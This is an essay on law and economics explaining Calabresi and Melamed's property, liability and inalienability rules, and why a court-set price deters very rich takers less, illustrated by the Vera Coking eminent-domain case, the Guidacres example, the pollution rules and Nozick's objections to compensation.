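# Very rich takers under liability rules: taking property at a court-set price

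## What is the difference between needing an owner's consent and paying compensation?

In the economic analysis of law, a liability rule lets one party take or destroy what belongs to another without the owner's consent if the taker pays a price set by a court or other public body. A property rule requires the owner's consent. Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed introduced the two terms in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972), and lawyers now use them to compare remedies across property, accident, contract and pollution law. The price under a liability rule is normally the same for every taker, so it restrains a very rich taker far less than one of modest means. An owner's protection may therefore depend on who wants the property.

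Vera Coking owned a three-storey house just off the Boardwalk in Atlantic City, New Jersey. According to *Atlantic City Condemnation*, an account by the Institute for Justice, the law firm that represented her, she turned down $1 million in 1983 from Bob Guccione, a publisher who wanted to build a casino there. Ten years later Donald Trump wanted her lot as surface parking for a $28.6 million hotel project beside his Trump Plaza casino, and he could not buy it either. He turned to the Casino Reinvestment Development Authority, a state agency with the power of eminent domain, which allowed it to take property without the owner's consent if it paid compensation. In May 1994 the agency offered Coking $251,250. It warned that it would sue if she refused, and it did so when she turned the offer down.

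If the agency had won, three neutral commissioners would have held hearings and set Coking's compensation, according to the judge's 1998 opinion in *Casino Reinvestment Development Authority v. Banin* (FindLaw's text). They would not have had to accept her own view of what the house was worth. The agency's figure was less than one per cent of the project's budget, and four times that figure would have been about 3.5 per cent. Neither price would have had much effect on the decision to build. Coking kept the house because the judge, who likened the arrangement to a blank check, found that nothing obliged Trump to keep using the land for the purposes that justified the taking.

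Around 2005, developers offered Edith Macefield $750,000 for her house in Seattle's fast-growing Ballard neighbourhood, according to Slate (2014). *A Holdout* (2008), a post on a blog about takings law, mentions an offer of $1 million. She refused, and the developers apparently never asked the government to condemn the property, so however much money they had, they could only offer her more.

### One house, three rules

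Both women said no, but the law gave their refusals different weight. Calabresi and Melamed trace that difference to two decisions that every legal system makes. First, the state must decide whose interest prevails when two people want incompatible things, such as noise and silence, or pollution and clean air. The winner holds an entitlement, a legal claim to have, use or be free from something. If the state doesn't decide, the stronger party gets its way. In their example, Taney owns a cabbage patch, and Marshall, who is bigger, will have the cabbages unless somebody stops him. Second, the state must decide how to protect Taney's claim.

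Under a property rule, anyone who wants an entitlement must get its holder's consent and pay a price the holder accepts. For example, the state decides who owns some cabbages, but the owner and the buyer decide what the cabbages are worth.

Under a liability rule, anyone the law allows may take or destroy an owner's entitlement by paying a price that a public body sets. That body may try to estimate what the owner would have sold it for, but an owner who says she would have asked for more has no remedy once the price is final.

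Under an inalienability rule, the law forbids the transfer even if both parties agree to it. Krauss (1998), in *Property Rules v. Liability Rules*, gives the right to vote and a person's claim to their own heart as examples.

Which rule applies depends on the situation, so one object can fall under all three. Calabresi and Melamed illustrate this with Taney's house. If Marshall wants to buy it, a property rule applies and Taney can refuse. If the government takes it by eminent domain, a liability rule applies and, provided the taking is lawful, Taney can dispute only the amount of compensation. If Taney is drunk or incompetent, an inalienability rule applies and he cannot sell even if he wants to. Similarly, a society may forbid the sale of kidneys and still award damages to someone who loses one in a car crash.

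Coking's house was protected by a property rule against Guccione, and against Trump as a would-be buyer. The agency sued to put the house under a liability rule for Trump's benefit. Krauss remarks that owners live with liability rules every day, although most people picture ownership as a right to refuse. In his example, Jill can get a court order to stop Jack from taking her car, but not to stop him from driving near it. If he wrecks it and has to compensate her, she typically receives its market price.

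### Why the law ever does without consent

The economic case for liability rules rests on a few measures of value. An owner's minimum selling price is the lowest sum they would voluntarily accept for something. A buyer's willingness to pay is the most they would pay for it, which depends on wealth as well as desire. Calabresi and Melamed observe that what Taney would pay for the right to make noise may depend on how rich he is. The surplus is the difference between the two. If an owner would sell a field for $8,000 and a buyer would pay up to $10,000, the surplus is $2,000, and any price in between leaves both better off.

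In this literature, an efficient allocation is usually one that maximises total willingness to pay. Richard Posner used "efficiency" this way, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Economic Analysis of Law*. Calabresi and Melamed speak of Pareto optimality, but *Introduction to Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed* (Kennedy and Fisher 2006) identifies their standard as the Kaldor-Hicks criterion: a change passes if those who gain could compensate those who lose and still come out ahead, whether or not they actually pay. The criterion measures gains and losses in dollars, but a dollar does not add the same amount of well-being for everyone. Economists usually assume that the marginal utility of money, the well-being a person gains from one more dollar, falls as that person gets richer. A rich bidder can therefore offer more for a house than a poor one while wanting it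 less.

Calabresi and Melamed's main example is a tract called Guidacres, which 1,000 people own in 1,000 identical parcels. A neighbouring town of 100,000 citizens wants a park there and would pay an average of $100 per citizen, or $10 million in all. Each owner values their parcel at $8,000, or $8 million in all. The park is worth $2 million more to the citizens than the land is to its owners, but under a property rule it may never open.

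But the town needs every parcel. An owner who guesses that the buyers could go as high as $10,000 has a reason to hide that $8,000 would do. Suppose half the owners ask for $12,000 and the other half for $8,000. The total is exactly $10 million, and the town gains nothing by building. If one more owner asks for $12,000 instead of $8,000, the total rises to $10,004,000 and the town won't build the park. The last owner to sign has the strongest position, because after buying 999 parcels at $8,000, the town would have $2,008,000 left and one parcel to buy.

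To economists, a holdout is an owner who refuses a price above their minimum to get more of the surplus. Journalists use the word more loosely, for anyone who will not sell, and Slate applies it to Macefield. In the economists' sense, she was a holdout only if her minimum was below $1 million, which no outsider could know.

Buyers can also prevent the sale. Suppose the owners agree to sell for $8 million. Some citizens, whom Calabresi and Melamed call freeloaders, may claim not to care about the park, hoping that others will pay for something everyone can use. If more than 20,000 citizens contribute nothing and the rest pay $100 each, the town cannot raise the $8 million.

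Eminent domain, coupled with a tax, removes both obstacles. A public body values each parcel at $8,000 and compels the sale, then taxes the citizens according to the benefit it estimates they will get. The town gets its park, and because the $8 million paid to the owners is only their minimum, the whole $2 million surplus goes to the townspeople. Calabresi and Melamed concede that money can sometimes solve the problem without compulsion. They suppose that keeping freeloaders out would cost $1 million, and that the advertising and cocktail parties needed to persuade owners to reveal their true valuations would cost $500,000. The total would then be $9.5 million, and the park would still be worth building. But if officials could do all the valuing for less than $1.5 million, the voluntary route would waste the difference.

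Much depends on that official valuation, and if Taney asks for $12,000, a court cannot tell whether he is bluffing or is that attached to his land. Hylton (2005), in *Property Rules and Liability Rules, Once Again*, argues that where buyer and seller can easily meet but may well fail to agree, the better rule depends on whether failed bargains harm society more than overriding owners' own valuations of their property. He reads eminent domain as a judgment that failed bargains do more harm. That judgment is easy to accept for Guidacres but harder for Coking's block, where Trump already controlled most of the land and, by the Institute for Justice's account, completed the hotel and casino without her lot or those of the two neighbours who were also fighting condemnation.

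Accidents need liability rules for a different reason. Drivers cannot bargain in advance with everyone they might hit, because they do not know who that will be, so requiring prior consent would in effect ban driving. Pollution often raises the Guidacres difficulty, because a factory would have to buy the consent of thousands of neighbours. Calabresi and Melamed work through four possible rules for pollution.

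### Why a thief cannot simply pay

If drivers and towns can pay compensation instead of getting consent, it might seem that thieves should be able to as well. Calabresi and Melamed report that beginning students ask why the law should not simply charge a robber the value of what he took. If he values it more than its owner does, the transfer looks efficient.

One reason to set the penalty for theft above the value of the goods is that the police do not catch every thief. If they catch one in four and the penalty equals the value of the goods, thieves pay on average only a quarter of that value. The penalty would have to be four times the value just to make stealing cost as much as buying. But Calabresi and Melamed hold that the penalty should exceed the value of the goods even if the police caught every thief.

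A court-set price only approximates what a thing is worth to its owner, so a thief's willingness to pay that price does not show that he values the thing more. Suppose Jill's car has a market price of $10,000, but she would not sell it for less than $15,000, and Jack would pay up to $12,000. They would not agree on a sale. But if Jack may take the car and pay $10,000, he will do so, gaining $2,000 while Jill loses $5,000. Even though Jack paid the full court-set price, the car has moved to the person who values it less, at a net loss of $3,000.

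The law accepts this risk of error with accidents because nobody could have asked for consent first, but a thief knows what he wants and who owns it, so he can make an offer. Calabresi and Melamed therefore add an "undefinable kicker" to his penalty, beyond the value of the goods and any adjustment for the odds of capture. It represents society's need to stop people from turning property rules into liability rules at will. Its size can't be calculated from the victim's loss, because the harm extends to everyone who relies on being asked before their property is taken. Hylton lists some effects of a breakdown in respect for property: people invest less in things that others may seize, plan over shorter periods and spend money on guarding what they have.

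Likewise, under section 2 of the Theft Act 1968 in England and Wales, a person who takes another's property may be acting dishonestly even if he is willing to pay for it.

Calabresi and Melamed note that thieves often lack the money to cover what they steal, so a duty to compensate would not deter them. A very rich taker can easily pay both the compensation and a fixed kicker, the penalty added on top of it. If the kicker consists only of money, he may treat the total as a somewhat higher price. Calabresi and Melamed saw that a legal system might link the severity of criminal sanctions to the wealth of the criminal or the victim. They thought the question fruitful but left it outside their article.

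## What did Calabresi and Melamed say about rich and poor?

Wealth matters more in the rest of the 1972 article than in its pages on theft. Calabresi and Melamed list three kinds of reason for giving an entitlement to one person instead of another: efficiency, distribution, and "other justice reasons", a category they admit they find hard to fill. Distribution covers how much wealth people have and whether they have the goods that a society wants everyone to have, such as education, clothes and bodily integrity.

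Calabresi and Melamed take no side on who should be richer. They write that every society has preferences about this, but one may favour a caste and another equality, and some people may think that lovers of silence are worthier than lovers of noise. Whatever the preference, the law inevitably affects who is richer, because an entitlement makes its holder better off. Suppose a society gives everyone the same amount of money and the right to make noise. Someone who enjoys making noise is then richer than a hermit who wants quiet. To cancel every such difference, the state would have to know everyone's tastes and tax each entitlement according to the benefit it brings its holder.

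A society can also choose which entitlements to give away and which to sell. It can leave people free from military service and pay volunteers, or require everyone to serve and let individuals buy their way out. Giving entitlements away does not always help the poor, because, as Calabresi and Melamed point out in a footnote, every free entitlement has a cost for someone. A free right to pollute, for instance, is expensive for people who want clean air. The effect on equality depends on how much rich and poor people want the entitlement and how much they want its opposite.

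### Goods that everyone should have

Economists call the particular things that a society wants its members to have merit goods. According to Calabresi and Melamed, a society will usually start by giving people an entitlement to such a good. If it thinks they should keep the good whatever they want, it will also forbid them to sell it. Calabresi and Melamed give the vote as one example. Nobody can tell what a vote will be worth to its holder in future, so no sum of money could reliably replace it. One person's vote may also be worth less if someone else can acquire more, which could explain why the law bans selling votes.

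If the society's preference is weaker, it lets people sell. Most of them may still keep the good, because few sales happen where buying and selling is very expensive. Calabresi and Melamed consider the initial entitlement nearly as effective in such cases as a ban on selling. But the entitlement has this effect only while takers have to buy. If an airport must bargain with thousands of neighbours for the right to disturb them, they will probably keep their quiet. A liability rule removes that obstacle by letting the airport pay damages that a court sets, so the neighbours would probably lose their quiet.

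Some objections to a market in merit goods are about inequality itself. In *A Broader View of the Cathedral* (2014), Calabresi uses the sale of body parts as an example. Many people dislike it because, given how wealth is distributed, organs would pass from the poor to the rich. They may equally dislike having officials decide who lives and who dies. He suggests that the best answer might be a very complex liability rule whose price copies neither the market nor an official allocation, though he doesn't work one out.

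### Why efficiency depends on the starting distribution

Calabresi and Melamed imagine two neighbours, Taney, who likes noise, and Marshall, who likes silence. They argue that even if the two men can bargain at no cost, the amount of noise they end up with depends on who holds the entitlement at the start. The entitlement makes its holder richer, which changes what each man would pay for noise or silence. The amount of noise would be the same either way only if neither man's desires changed with his wealth.

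Suppose Marshall is poor and can pay at most $500 a year for silence, but if he already had a right to it, he would not give it up for less than $2,000. Taney would pay up to $1,000 to make noise and would take $1,000 to stop. If the law entitles Taney to make noise, the noise continues because Marshall can't pay him $1,000 to stop. If it entitles Marshall to silence, the street stays quiet because Taney won't pay the $2,000 Marshall would require. Both results are efficient, in the sense that no further trade would leave both men better off. Calabresi and Melamed add that an efficient result under one distribution of wealth isn't necessarily better than an inefficient result under another.

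In cases like this, Krier and Schwab (1995), in *Property Rules and Liability Rules*, conclude that a judge cannot assign the entitlement to whoever values it most, because who values it most depends on who is given it. Environmental regulators face the same difficulty. Schläpfer and Vatn (2023), in *Regulation of externalities*, describe circular reasoning in which economists use existing rights to calculate the efficient level of pollution and then recommend a policy that changes those rights. They also cite evidence that the gap between what people would pay for something and what they would accept to give it up is far larger than differences in wealth would predict. They propose that policymakers decide who should hold the rights before anyone calculates a target.

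Calabresi made this point more strongly in later work. Geistfeld (2014), in *Risk Distribution and the Law of Torts*, quotes him as saying that efficiency, in the narrow sense of maximising wealth, is a "meaningless concept" without starting points or distributional values. Kennedy and Fisher report that, to Calabresi's dismay, most of the scholars who took up the 1972 framework asked only which rules were efficient.

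### Redistribution through the court-set price

The usual reason for a liability rule is that bargaining would cost too much or fail, as it might at Guidacres. But a liability rule requires a public body to set a price, and it can use that price to make some people richer and others poorer, an opportunity it doesn't have under a property rule. Calabresi and Melamed think that governments have done this. They write that compensation in both accident law and eminent domain has clearly varied with society's distributive goals, and that it is hard to explain as an attempt to match what the victim would have sold for.

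Calabresi returned to this subject in 2014 because he thought many writers, perhaps including himself, had treated the court-set price as a mere imitation of a market price. He argues that a society can set the price low to encourage takings or high to discourage them. His great-uncle kept an estate outside Bologna as farmland when he could have sold it for development. The authorities took it for an airport and paid only its value as farmland. The great-uncle thought the law was economically mistaken, but Calabresi suggests a state might deliberately use such a rule to push passive landowners to use their land more actively.

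Calabresi takes his example of a high price from *Kelo v. City of New London*, the 2005 case in which the US Supreme Court let a city take private homes for redevelopment by private developers. At the hearing, Justice Anthony Kennedy asked whether such owners should receive a premium, which Calabresi describes as a multiple of the market price, "say four times". Such a premium would help the owners but might not discourage a taker as rich as Trump.

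Calabresi and Melamed have reservations about using prices in this way. They call ad hoc decisions "always troublesome", especially when a court uses a dispute between two parties to deal with a much wider distributional problem. Officials may also price a loss at what they think the victim ought to feel rather than what the victim does feel. In a footnote, Calabresi and Melamed call this paternalism, which they do not always oppose, but they warn that it can enter the valuation "mindlessly". Even so, they think redistribution may sometimes work better this way than any other. They cite two earlier articles, one by Calabresi, suggesting that systematic programmes can at times waste more resources than case-by-case decisions.

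### The cheap-coal factory

Calabresi and Melamed used pollution as their main example of efficiency and equality working together. Lawyers traditionally saw three ways to settle a dispute between a polluter and its neighbours. Under rule one, the neighbours can get a court order stopping the pollution, so the polluter needs their consent. Under rule two, the polluter may continue if it pays them damages. Under rule three, it may pollute freely, and the neighbours must persuade it to stop. Calabresi and Melamed added rule four, under which the neighbours may stop the pollution if they pay the polluter compensation that a public body sets. Here the polluter owns the entitlement, and the neighbours are the takers.

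In the example, a factory burns cheap coal and pollutes a very wealthy part of town. The factory employs many low-paid workers, and its customers are mostly poor. The society wants more equality. Calabresi and Melamed give no figures, so suppose that cleaner coal would cost the factory an extra $1 million a year and that clean air is worth $3,000 a year to each of 500 homeowners, or $1.5 million a year in all. Switching to cleaner coal is then efficient.

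| Rule | What the factory does | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| One: homeowners can forbid the pollution | Buys cleaner coal | The factory pays $1 million, at the risk of lost jobs and higher prices |
| Two: factory may pollute if it pays damages | Buys cleaner coal, since damages would be $1.5 million | The same as under rule one |
| Three: factory may pollute freely | Probably goes on polluting | Homeowners suffer $1.5 million of harm |
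| Four: homeowners can stop the pollution if they compensate the factory | Buys cleaner coal | Homeowners pay $1 million, or $2,000 each |

Rule one ends the pollution, but Calabresi and Melamed call its distributional effect disastrous because the burden falls on a business that poor people depend on. The rule may also be inefficient if the court has misjudged the harm. If clean air were worth only $600,000 to the homeowners, the factory would do better to buy their consent than to buy the coal, but a few holdouts among the 500 people could prevent the deal. Under rule two, the factory would pay the $600,000 and keep polluting, so the rule tests whether clean air is worth its cost. But when the harm really is $1.5 million, rule two burdens the factory as much as rule one does and might close it.

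Rule three protects the workers and customers but leaves the air dirty. Together the homeowners could afford to pay for cleaner coal, but freeloaders who leave the others to pay could prevent the purchase, as they could at Guidacres.

Rule four gives each homeowner air worth $3,000 for $2,000. The factory recovers its extra costs, so it has no reason to cut jobs or raise prices. The rule is also as good a test of clean air's value as rule two. If the air were worth only $600,000, the homeowners would not pay $1 million for it, and the factory would keep its cheap coal. Since both liability rules can reach the efficient result, a society can choose between them on other grounds. Kennedy and Fisher suggest the choice might depend on which side is more deserving or wealthier.

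A court in Arizona reached a similar solution in 1972, apparently without knowing of the article. Krier and Schwab describe how the developer Del Webb extended a retirement community to within 500 feet of Spur Industries' cattle feedlots, then sued over the flies and the smell. The state's supreme court ordered the feedlots to move, for the residents' sake, but made Del Webb pay the reasonable cost of moving or closing them because the developer had chosen to build there. This differed slightly from rule four, since the court gave Del Webb no choice about paying.

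Rule four is much harder to apply with 500 separate homeowners. Somebody has to decide for all of them whether to stop the pollution. If only volunteers pay, others will enjoy the clean air for nothing, and if everyone must pay, a court has to charge people who may deny that they benefit. Calabresi and Melamed concede that the problems of coercion may be "extremely severe", and they expect political bodies to use the rule more often than courts.

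The example also depends on the homeowners' wealth. If 500 poor families lived in the same houses and could pay only $1,000 each, clean air would count as worth $500,000 and cleaner coal would no longer be efficient, even though the smoke would do the families just as much physical harm.

### When the taker is rich and the owner is not

Under rule four, the rich homeowners have the power to take, but the result favours the poor, so Calabresi and Melamed use distribution as an argument for a liability rule. People who worry about very rich takers use distribution to argue against such rules. The two arguments are consistent, because Calabresi and Melamed say that an "equally good hypothetical" could support any of the four rules.

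Liscow (2014), in *Reducing Inequality on the Cheap*, reverses the positions, so that rich people own the factory and poor people breathe its smoke. This is probably more common, since he cites a research review finding that poor and minority households systematically live in more polluted neighbourhoods. Rule four would now make the poor pay for clean air. Rule two would give them damages but let the factory decide whether to pollute. If the harm is $600,000 and cleaner coal still costs $1 million, the factory would pay the damages, keep polluting and save $400,000. Under rule one, the residents could forbid the pollution and, if they bargained as a group, ask for up to $1 million to allow it, so a society that wanted equality might prefer that rule.

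A court could instead raise the damages. In footnote 61 Calabresi and Melamed mention this option for cases where the victims are poor, and refer back to their warning about ad hoc methods. If the court doubled the damages to $1.2 million, the factory would buy cleaner coal, spending $1 million to prevent $600,000 of harm. The residents would get clean air but no money. If the coal cost $1.5 million, the factory would pay the higher damages and keep polluting. A court that did not know the factory's costs could not predict which would happen.

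A ban on transfer would not always help the poor either. Calabresi and Melamed imagine a town whose citizens have a right to clean water that they may not sell. The rule might preserve a resort for the very wealthy and keep out a chemical factory that could have employed the townspeople. How any of these rules affects equality depends on the facts, and three facts distinguish the coal factory from a case like Coking's.

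One difference between the two cases is who may take. The smoke already harms the homeowners, and they can take only the factory's freedom to burn cheap coal. Coking's house did Trump no harm. He wanted the land under it, and a public agency was willing to use its powers to get it for him.

The price-setter's task also differs. In the coal example, a public body can check the factory's extra costs against its fuel bills, and full payment protects the workers. A house has a market price, but no bill shows what it is worth to the person living there. A market-based price is the same whether or not the taker is richer than the owner, so it does nothing for equality unless officials adjust it.

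A factory that loses money and gets the same amount back can go on as before, but an owner who must give up her home for cash no longer has the home. Calabresi and Melamed include owning property, along with silence and bodily integrity, among the things that a society may prefer people to have.

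## Why does a taker's wealth matter if the owner is compensated?

Suppose the lowest price at which the owner of a house would sell is $400,000. That figure covers everything she would lose, including her attachment to the place and the trouble of moving. If a court lets someone take the house and makes him pay her $400,000, he gains and she is, by her own reckoning, no worse off. The money will buy her the same things whether it comes from a schoolteacher or the richest person in the world, so the taker's wealth seems not to matter.

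The strongest argument for ignoring a taker's wealth is that the owner is compensated. This argument follows from a standard definition of compensation. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick wrote that something fully compensates a person for a loss if it leaves them no worse off than they would have been without the loss. Some economists use the Pareto criterion, under which a change must not make anybody worse off. In *Tort Damages* (1998), a survey of economic research on compensation for injuries, Arlen reports that under this criterion a defendant's wealth should not affect the damages.

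The argument assumes that someone can work out how well off the owner would otherwise have been. Nozick admits to ignoring some difficulties here, such as whether compensation for an owner whose position was already improving should restore her earlier position or bring her to the one she would have reached. For a house in a neighbourhood growing as fast as Edith Macefield's, the two sums could differ greatly.

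A taker's wealth can still matter in four ways. The court-set price may be below the lowest price the owner would accept, so she loses, and a rich person can afford to take for weaker reasons. If the price only equals that minimum, the taker keeps all the gain from the transfer. A rich person's willingness to pay may overstate how much he benefits, so a taking can count as efficient even though it does more harm than good. A rich person can also take many properties, and a town can cope with losing one house more easily than with losing a thousand to the same person.

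### What a market price leaves out

Courts can't observe an owner's minimum selling price. In American eminent domain cases, the constitutional standard is fair market value, roughly what similar properties sell for. Fennell (2013), in *Just Enough*, lists three things this standard leaves out: any value the owner places on the property above its market price, her chance of selling it for more than her minimum, and her freedom to decide when to sell.

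Most scholars believe market value therefore pays owners too little. Lee (2013), in *Just Undercompensation*, calls this a well-established consensus and challenges it. As Fennell describes his argument, market prices already include a typical amount of attachment, because sellers in general won't move until the price makes up for lost memories, moving costs and the effort of making new friends. On this view, only unusually strong attachment would go unpaid.

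Fennell replies that people who sell their homes are not typical owners. Many have found a job elsewhere or want to move in with a partner, and others never liked the house much. She imagines two identical houses, one whose owner values it at $200,000 and one whose owner values it at $300,000, and two buyers who would each pay up to $250,000. The buyers bid against each other until one gets the first house for just under $250,000. The price would be the same if the second owner valued hers at $3 million. Fennell compares this with second-hand wedding rings. Many of the sellers have been through a breakup, so nobody expects the price to include what a devoted spouse feels about their ring.

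Lee and Fennell agree that compensation at market value includes nothing for the owner's lost freedom to choose when to sell. Lee would add the same fixed sum for each person, reasoning that everyone's autonomy is worth the same however expensive their house. Fennell doubts that money can make up for this loss at all.

In practice the shortfall may be smaller than the legal standard suggests. Fennell cites a study of New York City cases from 1990 to 2003 in which offers and court awards tended to exceed estimated market value. Garnett, in *The Neglected Political Economy of Eminent Domain* (2006), argues that officials may avoid property people are strongly attached to, and discusses evidence that Chicago's freeways were rerouted in the 1950s to spare Catholic churches. But officials planning a road can often choose another route, whereas a private taker who wants one particular house won't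 be satisfied with another.

If the owner wouldn't willingly sell her house for less than $600,000 and the court sets the price at $400,000, she loses $200,000 whoever takes it. That loss is more likely when potential takers are very rich, because a richer person doesn't have to want the house as much for $400,000 to seem worth paying.

### How much a rich taker has to want the house

Economists often model the well-being a person gets from money as the natural logarithm (ln) of their wealth. Under this assumption, a one per cent rise in wealth adds the same well-being at any level of wealth, so each extra dollar adds less as a person gets richer.

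Let W be the taker's wealth, D the court-set price and g the well-being he would get from having the house, in the same units. If he leaves the house alone, his well-being is ln(W). If he takes it, he has less money but also has the house, so his well-being is ln(W − D) + g. He gains by taking when

g > ln(W) − ln(W − D) = −ln(1 − D/W).

When the price is a small part of his wealth, the right-hand side is very close to D/W, the share of his wealth he must pay. Someone a thousand times richer will therefore take the house even if he gets only about a thousandth of the benefit.

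Setting the two sides of the same equation equal and solving for the price gives the most he would pay, W(1 − e^−g), where e is about 2.718. The last column of the table uses g = 0.01, which is about the gain in well-being from a one per cent increase in wealth.

| Taker's wealth | Benefit needed to take at $400,000 | Willingness to pay when g = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 0.223 | About $19,900 |
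| $1 billion | 0.0004 | $9.95 million |
| $1 trillion | 0.0000004 | $9.95 billion |

A person with $2 million would take the house only if they valued it as much as seeing their wealth grow to $2.5 million. For the billionaire and the trillionaire, the $400,000 price is small even compared with their income. If all three earn 4 per cent a year on their wealth, the price equals five years' income for the person with $2 million, less than four days' for the billionaire and about five minutes' for the trillionaire.

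Suppose again that the owner's minimum is $600,000, but the billionaire's benefit is only 0.0005. He would pay up to about $500,000, so he takes the house for $400,000. He gains the equivalent of $100,000 and the owner loses $200,000. Someone with $2 million and the same slight desire would pay only about $1,000, so they would not take it. A very rich person might therefore take an underpriced house on a whim, which neighbours of ordinary means would be less likely to do.

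If the value of a dollar falls more slowly than the logarithm implies as people get richer, the differences between the three takers are smaller, and if it falls faster, they are larger. The comparison also assumes that the same number stands for the same benefit in different people, which nobody can check directly.

Judges have disagreed about how much a fixed payment matters to rich people. In *Kemezy v. Peters*, a 1996 case about a policeman who had beaten a man with a nightstick in a bowling alley, Judge Richard Posner accepted that a heavy award may be "a mere pinprick" to a very rich person. But he added that "rich people are not famous for being indifferent to money", and expected them to think twice if they had to pay a multiple of the harm. The opinion appears in CALI's *Punitive Damages*, a chapter of an online casebook.

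The calculation partly supports him. Everyone takes only when their willingness to pay exceeds the price, so the billionaire leaves the house alone if he would pay only $300,000 for it. But wealth changes how much a taker must want the house to be willing to pay the price. Tripling the price to $1.2 million would raise the benefit the billionaire needs from 0.0004 to 0.0012, still far below the 0.223 that the person with $2 million needs at the original price.

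### When wealth does not weaken the price

So far the taker has wanted the house for its own sake. If a taker wants property only to make money, his wealth doesn't affect whether he gains by taking it. Suppose a lot would add $300,000 to a hotel's profits. A developer who takes it for $400,000 loses $100,000, whether he started with $2 million or $1 trillion. If the lot would add $500,000, he gains $100,000 in either case. The value he places on an extra dollar doesn't matter, because both the gain and the cost are in dollars. In symbols, ln(W − D + profit) is greater than ln(W) exactly when the profit is greater than D.

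Donald Trump wanted Vera Coking's lot for hotel parking, so the attempt to take it probably had more to do with the project's value than with a billionaire's whim. The agency's offer was small relative to the project's budget, and it would have been just as small for a much poorer developer with the same plan and a bank loan. A valuable project can make a court-set price easy to pay regardless of the taker's personal wealth.

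A profit motive also does not prevent takings that cause a net loss when the court sets the price too low. If Coking would have accepted no less than $600,000, the court had set the price at $400,000, and a developer could have made $500,000 from the lot before paying her, any developer would have taken it. The developer would have gained $100,000 and Coking would have lost $200,000, a net loss of $100,000.

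Wealth also makes no difference to an agent that values resources linearly, meaning that each extra dollar is worth as much to it as the one before. For example, a philanthropist might spend everything on a vaccination programme that always saves one life per $5,000. Spending $400,000 on a house would mean saving 80 fewer lives, however much money the philanthropist had left. Even with a trillion dollars, the philanthropist would have no reason to take the house unless having it did more good than saving 80 lives. This assumes there are always more people to vaccinate at the same cost. If the programme ran out of people who needed the vaccine, extra dollars would lose some of their value and the price would deter the philanthropist less.

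Much of the legal dispute about wealth and deterrence depends on which of these descriptions fits. In *Punitive Damages and the Rule of Law*, Abraham and Jeffries (1989) argue that a defendant's wealth is irrelevant to deterring undesirable conduct, and that courts should exclude evidence of it when setting punitive damages, the payments meant to punish and deter. Arlen explains that wealth is irrelevant to maximising total well-being if everyone gets the same benefit from a dollar at every level of wealth. If the benefit falls as people get richer, wealth is relevant in a simple model, where richer people should spend more on avoiding harm because they lose less well-being from each dollar they spend, and higher damages can make them do so.

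Companies usually fit the profit-seeking case better than individuals do. The opinion in *Kemezy* cites an earlier ruling, *Zazú Designs v. L'Oréal*, for the point that people, but not institutions, value an extra dollar less as they get richer. But a company may pursue its founder's tastes if the founder controls it and nobody can insist on profits. A rich person may also run one business strictly for profit and use another to acquire places he likes.

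Great wealth still gives profit-seekers and linear agents one advantage: they don't need anyone else's money. At $400,000 each, a thousand houses cost $400 million. A developer with $2 million would have to convince a lender or investors that the scheme was likely to make a profit, and they might refuse. A billionaire could use his own money, and a trillionaire would need only 0.04 per cent of his, though the price would still affect what they thought was worth taking.

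### Who gets the surplus

If the court sets the price at exactly $400,000 for the owner whose minimum is $400,000, she receives that amount under the liability rule. The billionaire with a benefit of 0.01 would pay up to $9.95 million for her house, so the surplus is $9.55 million, and he keeps all of it.

If the taker needed the owner's consent, they would have to agree on a price between $400,000 and $9.95 million. Fennell expects buyers and sellers with equal bargaining power to settle, on average, halfway between their limits. Here that is about $5.2 million, so the owner gets nearly $4.8 million less under the liability rule. If the taker were a trillionaire with the same benefit, the halfway price would be about $5 billion, even though the owner's house and her feelings about it would be the same.

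An even bargain is a benchmark, and actual bargains may divide the gain differently. An owner who doesn't know how rich the buyer is, or who needs money quickly, may accept much less. If the billionaire would be equally happy with the house next door and could buy it for $450,000, he will not pay more than that for hers, and the midpoint falls to $425,000. Owners can make large gains mainly when they have something a rich buyer can't easily replace. Fennell likens property essential to an important project to "a winning lottery ticket".

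Bob Guccione needed Coking's consent to buy her house. Eleven years after his offer, the agency, which could sue for the house, offered about a quarter as much. The difference gives some idea of how much consent can matter, but it isn't a precise measure of the legal rule's effect, since local land values could have changed in the meantime.

### Nozick on crossing boundaries for a price

Nozick discusses this division of the surplus in chapter 4 of his book, where he pictures a person's rights as a boundary and asks why others shouldn't be free to cross it whenever they pay full compensation. Allowing this would always set the price at the lowest the owner would accept, which is the best possible result for the buyer.

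Nozick says that nobody has an acceptable theory of a just price, but that nobody has given a reason why every exchange should be on the terms one side likes most. He calls this way of dividing the benefits "unfair and arbitrary". He considers making the taker pay what the taker and the owner would have agreed on beforehand, which he calls market compensation, but writes that the best way to discover that price is to let them negotiate.

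This argument applies to any buyer, but wealth matters because it can increase the sum in dispute. If a neighbour would pay $420,000 for the $400,000 house, the owner's half of the surplus is $10,000, and losing that may not seem to justify a new rule. If the buyer is the billionaire, she loses nearly $4.8 million.

Nozick also questions the assumption that the owner has a fixed minimum price. Someone who knows that several people want her property may start to value it at what they would pay. Once she learns that a billionaire is interested, $400,000 may no longer satisfy her. To calculate full compensation, a court would have to separate what she wants from what she knows about other people's wants, and Nozick says that nobody has shown how to do this. A court that accepts her new minimum makes the price depend on the taker's wealth, while a court that ignores it can no longer say that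 the payment leaves her as content as before.

Nozick rejects limiting the objection to people who take property in order to use it, which would let those who damage it as a side effect pay only full compensation. The cheap-coal factory, for example, has no use for its neighbours' houses, but he argues that a place to dump waste is also a resource with a market price. By damaging the neighbours' air without their consent, the factory gets the use of something it might otherwise have had to buy.

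Nozick's other main argument is that paying the eventual victim does nothing for everyone else who was afraid. Someone might think a neighbour lucky to have collected $2,000 for a broken arm. But if a stranger told that person he might break their arm next month, and would pay $2,000 if he did, they would spend the month anxious and jumping at noises. Nozick does not think that all takings cause such fear, and says he would not spend a month worrying that someone might take his car and fully compensate him for it. He doesn't discuss homes at this point, but people might well fear losing one, since that is a greater upheaval than losing a car.

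Nozick then considers a person who offers to compensate everybody his announcement frightens, and says this would be too expensive for almost anyone. A trillionaire could afford it, since paying $1,000 each to a million frightened people would cost $1 billion, or 0.1 per cent of his wealth. Nozick has two other replies that don't depend on cost. People might worry about announcements they hadn't heard, and nobody would compensate them for that. It would also be almost impossible to know what price they would have accepted beforehand for being frightened, because fear feels different once the danger has passed.

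### Does a veto reward holdouts?

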